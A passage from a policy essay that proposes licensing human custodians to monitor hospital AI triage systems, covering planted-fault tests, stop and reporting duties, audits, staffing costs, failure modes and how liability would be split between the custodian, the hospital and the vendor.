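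The point about supply is strong. The point about government capacity is a stronger objection to public inspection than to licensing, since a state can license auditors without doing the audits. The argument also concerns auditors, who choose their hours and can postpone a job until they have enough staff. But a hospital must have someone on duty whenever its AI is running, and a mistake can hurt a patient the same night. It would be reasonable to license the people on duty and the lead auditor who signs the report, and let the rest of the audit team work without a licence, which would leave room for the academics, journalists and public interest groups whom Raji and her colleagues wanted to include.

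### An illustration: licensing the custodians of a triage system

AI already does some triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that an AI voice agent will answer calls at all eight of the institute's North Carolina locations, after a pilot reduced the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two thirds.

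The scheme below is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions except where a source is cited. A hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day. An AI system reads each patient's symptoms and vital signs and suggests one of five levels of urgency, which a nurse can accept or change. Each nurse judges one patient at a time, so a custodian monitors all the suggestions for patterns that no single nurse would see. The custodian can switch the system off.

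The law would require a custodian for any AI system whose errors could seriously injure someone and whose safety depends on a person noticing those errors in time. Triage systems would qualify, unlike programs that order bandages, because patients ranked too low may deteriorate while they wait. Ranking patients too high also does harm, since it uses scarce staff and worsens crowding for everyone else, as *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* explains.

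*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI tools underestimated the urgency of between 2% and 17.2% of cases and overestimated it in between 8% and 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The 17.2% figure came from 877 assessments, and by the rule of three, even zero serious events in that many would be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 290.

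An operating licence would allow its holder to maintain and supervise the triage system, and an audit licence would allow its holder to lead audits of it. A person could hold both but could not audit a hospital where they had worked on the system. The operating licence would have a portable part, covering statistics, record-keeping and the duty to report faults, and a separate authorisation for this triage system. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) similarly proposes narrower credentials for specific kinds of AI-assisted work.

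A licence could require an entry test on the real system. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist with a live test, in which an examiner watches overseers work for a set time to see whether they detect and correct bad outputs. The checklist is cheaper, but only the live test shows whether a person can do the job. Clinicians could meet every item on the checklist and still rely too much on the AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

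Candidates would work through 600 past cases on a copy of the hospital's own system. At a minute each, that would take ten hours, or two shifts. Thirty of the cases would contain a planted fault. To pass, a candidate would have to catch at least 24 of these and wrongly overturn no more than 28 of the 570 sound cases. Someone who normally catches 60% of faults would pass less than 2% of the time, and someone who catches 90% would fail less than 3% of the time. Faults would be more common in the test than in ordinary work, so most candidates would catch a larger share of them in the test than on the job. The test would also include one general failure, such as a model that starts ranking every patient a level too low, to measure how quickly the candidate stops it.

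**A retest after a major change.** The vendor should not decide what counts as major. Before each update, the hospital would run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases. Custodians would retake the test if more than 20 cases changed level, or if the new version lowered the level of any patient who had turned out to need critical care. The second condition matters because a change that affected only people with chest pain might move 20 cases or fewer. As with a reactor's controls, any change to the model would need the consent of the licence holder on duty.

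### Stopping the system and reporting faults

The custodian on duty could stop the system at once without asking a manager. Nurses would then assign urgency levels themselves, using one of the standard scales hospitals already have. To keep them in practice, the department would run one shift a month without the AI.

A custodian who stops a good system out of nervousness could hurt people too. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Under the scheme, a senior doctor would review every stop within an hour, but restarting the system would need a second licensed custodian's signature.

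Custodians would report serious faults to the hospital and the licensing body at the same time, within 24 hours. The hospital could not dismiss or demote a custodian for reporting in good faith. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists late reports, incomplete data and poor traceability between systems among the likely failures in healthcare. Reporting to both at once would remove some of the delay, but fixing incomplete data and poor traceability depends on good records.

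Software would log the model's version, each suggestion, each change by a nurse and each action by the custodian, who would sign the log at the end of the shift. The licensing body would hold a copy that neither the hospital nor the custodian could alter later. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* objects that licensing cannot express what a credential means when the judgment came from a machine. Unlike an engineer with a seal, a custodian could not honestly claim to have directed the work. The signature could instead confirm that the custodian was on duty, which version was running, which cases they examined and what they did about any fault, but it would not guarantee that all 200 patients had the right level.

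### Checking the custodian's work

Once a year, the licensing body would assign an outside auditor to the hospital and pay the auditor from a central fund, as researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. The auditor would rerun a sample of stored cases, read the log and interview custodians without their managers present. The auditor could also use hospital records to count the patients ranked as low priority by the system who needed intensive care within a day. This measure is imperfect because some patients get worse for reasons unrelated to waiting, but a sudden rise would show the auditor where to look.

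A second auditor would repeat a random fifth of the audits. In a region with 50 such hospitals, that would mean ten repeat audits a year. The hospital would keep the version of the model that the first auditor examined. If the two auditors' results differed a lot, the licensing body would ask why before the first auditor could take another assignment.

Between audits, the hospital would test custodians by planting faults in the cases of imaginary patients, who would appear only on the custodian's screen so that no nurse could act on them. Missing one planted fault would not be an offence, but a custodian whose catch rate stayed below the pass mark for two quarters would stop work until they had retrained and passed again. A custodian who falsified the log or hid a known fault would lose their licence. If three of the hospital's custodians fell below the pass mark at the same time, the licensing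 body would first examine the workload and the model, since the cause is more likely to be something they share. Public records would show suspensions and revocations, and a custodian could not escape an open case by resigning, as some doctors have.

Each year, an audit office that answers to the legislature would re-decide a random sample of the licensing body's cases, including dropped complaints, and publish how often it disagreed and in which direction.

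### Six people for one post

Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each custodian works 36 hours, the hospital needs 168 ÷ 36 = 4.7 people, or five in practice, before allowing for leave. If holidays, sickness and training take each person away for eight weeks a year, average availability falls to 30.5 hours a week, and the hospital needs 5.5 people, or six in practice. If one of the six resigned, the other five would each have to work about three extra hours a week until a replacement had passed the test.

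With 200 patients a day, a custodian would have just over seven minutes per patient on average, though much less on a busy evening. That is far longer than 29 seconds and leaves time to look for patterns.

Suppose a custodian costs the hospital $150,000 a year and licensing raises that by 15%, the wage increase Kleiner and Soltas found.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Six custodians | $1,035,000 | The hospital |
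| Outside audit | $100,000 | A central fund, from a charge on hospitals and vendors |
| A one-in-five chance of a repeat audit | $20,000 | The same fund |
| Test cases and licence fees | $45,000 | The vendor for retests that its updates cause, and the hospital for the rest |
| Total | $1,200,000 | |

This comes to about $16 per visit. American regulators typically value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the scheme would be worth its cost if it prevented one death about every 11 years. That seems plausible for a busy emergency department, but nobody has measured it.

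Charging vendors for a retest each time they change the model significantly gives them a reason to combine updates and test them well. The hospital would probably pass its own share of the cost on to patients and insurers. It could also cover some of it with money the AI saves. If an AI takes over as many calls as Duke's did, the hospital may need fewer nurse hours on the telephone, though it would be unwise to budget the same savings for two purposes.

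A small hospital with 40 patients a day would pay about $82 per visit for the same arrangement. Five such hospitals could share one custodian, who would watch the same model at all of them remotely. Another option is to license the nurses already on duty. Testing 30 nurses for ten hours each at $75 an hour would cost $22,500 per round, far less than six new posts. But a nurse with a waiting room full of patients has little time to look for patterns, and would often be checking suggestions they had already accepted.

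### Four ways it could fail

*Management overrules the custodian.* On a crowded Saturday night, a custodian notices that the system is ranking patients with stomach pain too low and stops it. The queue grows, and a manager wants the system back on. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, begins with a fictional nurse who spends a week failing to find anyone on staff able to override an AI scheduling system. She is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a right to override is useless if the software gives nobody a way to do it. In this scheme, the software would not restart without a second custodian's signature, so the manager could not overrule the first custodian alone.

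The manager could still call whichever of the other five custodians is most likely to agree, or give the first one bad shifts for the next year. If the same person kept approving restarts, the pattern would be visible in the log. It is harder to prove that bad shifts are retaliation. The scheme would probably withstand an open order to restart, but it would do less well against quiet pressure.

*The model changes overnight.* A vendor that runs the model on its own computers could replace it without telling anyone. The contract would forbid this, but the hospital would still need a way to detect it. Each night it could send the system the same 300 past cases and compare the answers with the previous night's. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same case, this check would detect an update that changes 1% of answers about 95% of the time, and one that changes 0.1% about 26% of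 the time. It would therefore miss many small changes, including some dangerous ones. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, with a custodian watching every case until the system is retested.

*Too few people qualify.* The scheme as described fails this test. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need six custodians each and only 2,000 people qualify in the first year. Two thirds of the hospitals would have to break the law or switch the AI off, and switching it off would deprive their patients of any benefit it brought.

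The shortage has some precedent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says European data protection law required companies to appoint qualified privacy officers faster than the field could train them, and it puts the remaining gap in the tens of thousands worldwide. It offers a certificate in AI governance, so it benefits if the shortage seems urgent, but the history still suggests that a licensing rule could require custodians faster than they can be trained.

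It would be better to begin with the largest hospitals and give current staff a two-year provisional licence, using planted faults to test their competence, than to exempt people who already do the work. Exemptions would fill posts quickly, but they would also admit people whose skill nobody had measured. Kleiner and Soltas note that such exemptions push the costs of licensing onto later entrants, which helps explain why existing workers often support licensing. For audits, Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work, which increases the supply of labour and trains future auditors.

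Competing licensers may also be tempted to lower their standards. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that organisations selling competing credentials for AI auditors may offer quicker, cheaper and worse training to win customers. They wanted governments to set a minimum standard. A single public examination would set one for custodians.

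A national licence would also help, because in a profession this small, a hospital in one state may well need someone who qualified in another. Blair and Chung, in *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, cite a finding that state licences reduce workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licences have no such effect.

*The developer moves elsewhere.* A developer that dislikes the rules would gain little by moving its offices to a state or country without them, because the licence depends on where the hospital uses the system. It could instead refuse to sell to hospitals in places that require a licence, or refuse to supply the old versions and version numbers that custodians need. It probably wouldn't carry out this threat against a large state, but a small one might lose access to a good product. The scheme also wouldn't cover patients who describe their symptoms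 to a foreign company's chatbot instead of going to a hospital. And it wouldn't protect against an advanced model that could cause harm anywhere, whatever the licensing law where its users live, so the rules for such models would have to apply to the developer.

### Should the company carry the liability instead?

A good argument against licensing individuals is that they do not control most of the risk. The vendor trains the model, and the hospital buys it, sets the staffing and decides how long patients wait. If both had to pay in full for the injuries they caused, each would have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them. The hospital might decide that $1.2 million would save more lives if spent on eight more nurses than on six custodians and their auditors, but a licensing law takes that choice away. It also restricts the supply of workers, and a custodian who earns $150,000 a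 year could never pay a patient $5 million.

This argument is right about who should pay, but it depends on companies expecting to pay in full. A vendor with $5 million in assets could not pay for $50 million of harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance could help, but Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which leave some companies with only their own money. Many patients will also never discover that the AI made a mistake, so they will not seek compensation.

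The law can make such claims easier. EU countries must adopt a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Bauer says it can require companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That will help patients who suspect a problem. A separate directive on AI liability would have gone further, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

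Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that companies show their oversight is good by signing a contract to pay if it fails. In Bauer's model, such a promise is the only way to certify oversight, because customers can't see whether the human backup is real. But a court might refuse to enforce a promise to pay much more than the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce one. Planted faults measure the backup more directly, and before anyone gets hurt.

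Making the individual pay would be worse than either. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* raises the possibility of a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for the AI outputs they sign, even if they weren't careless. It would be unreasonable for a custodian with 200 patients a day to accept this without insurance, and the hospital could use the custodian to deflect blame. Langenbucher rejects strict liability even for firms that check compliance with AI laws. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled definition, new firms have little reputation to lose, and the public expects a certificate to cover more than it does. Under strict liability, firms would carry out excessive and inefficient checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors may even need legal protection, though they admit that it would be hard to design well.

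Company liability and individual licences can work together if they apply to different things. The hospital and the vendor would pay for injuries, including those caused by a custodian's honest mistake. The custodian would risk the licence only for their own misconduct, such as signing a false log, hiding a fault or working without the required test. The hospital could not then reduce what it owes a patient by showing that a custodian should have caught the error. Its insurer would also have good reason to ask how often the hospital's custodians catch errors, and could charge more if the rate was low or nobody had measured it.
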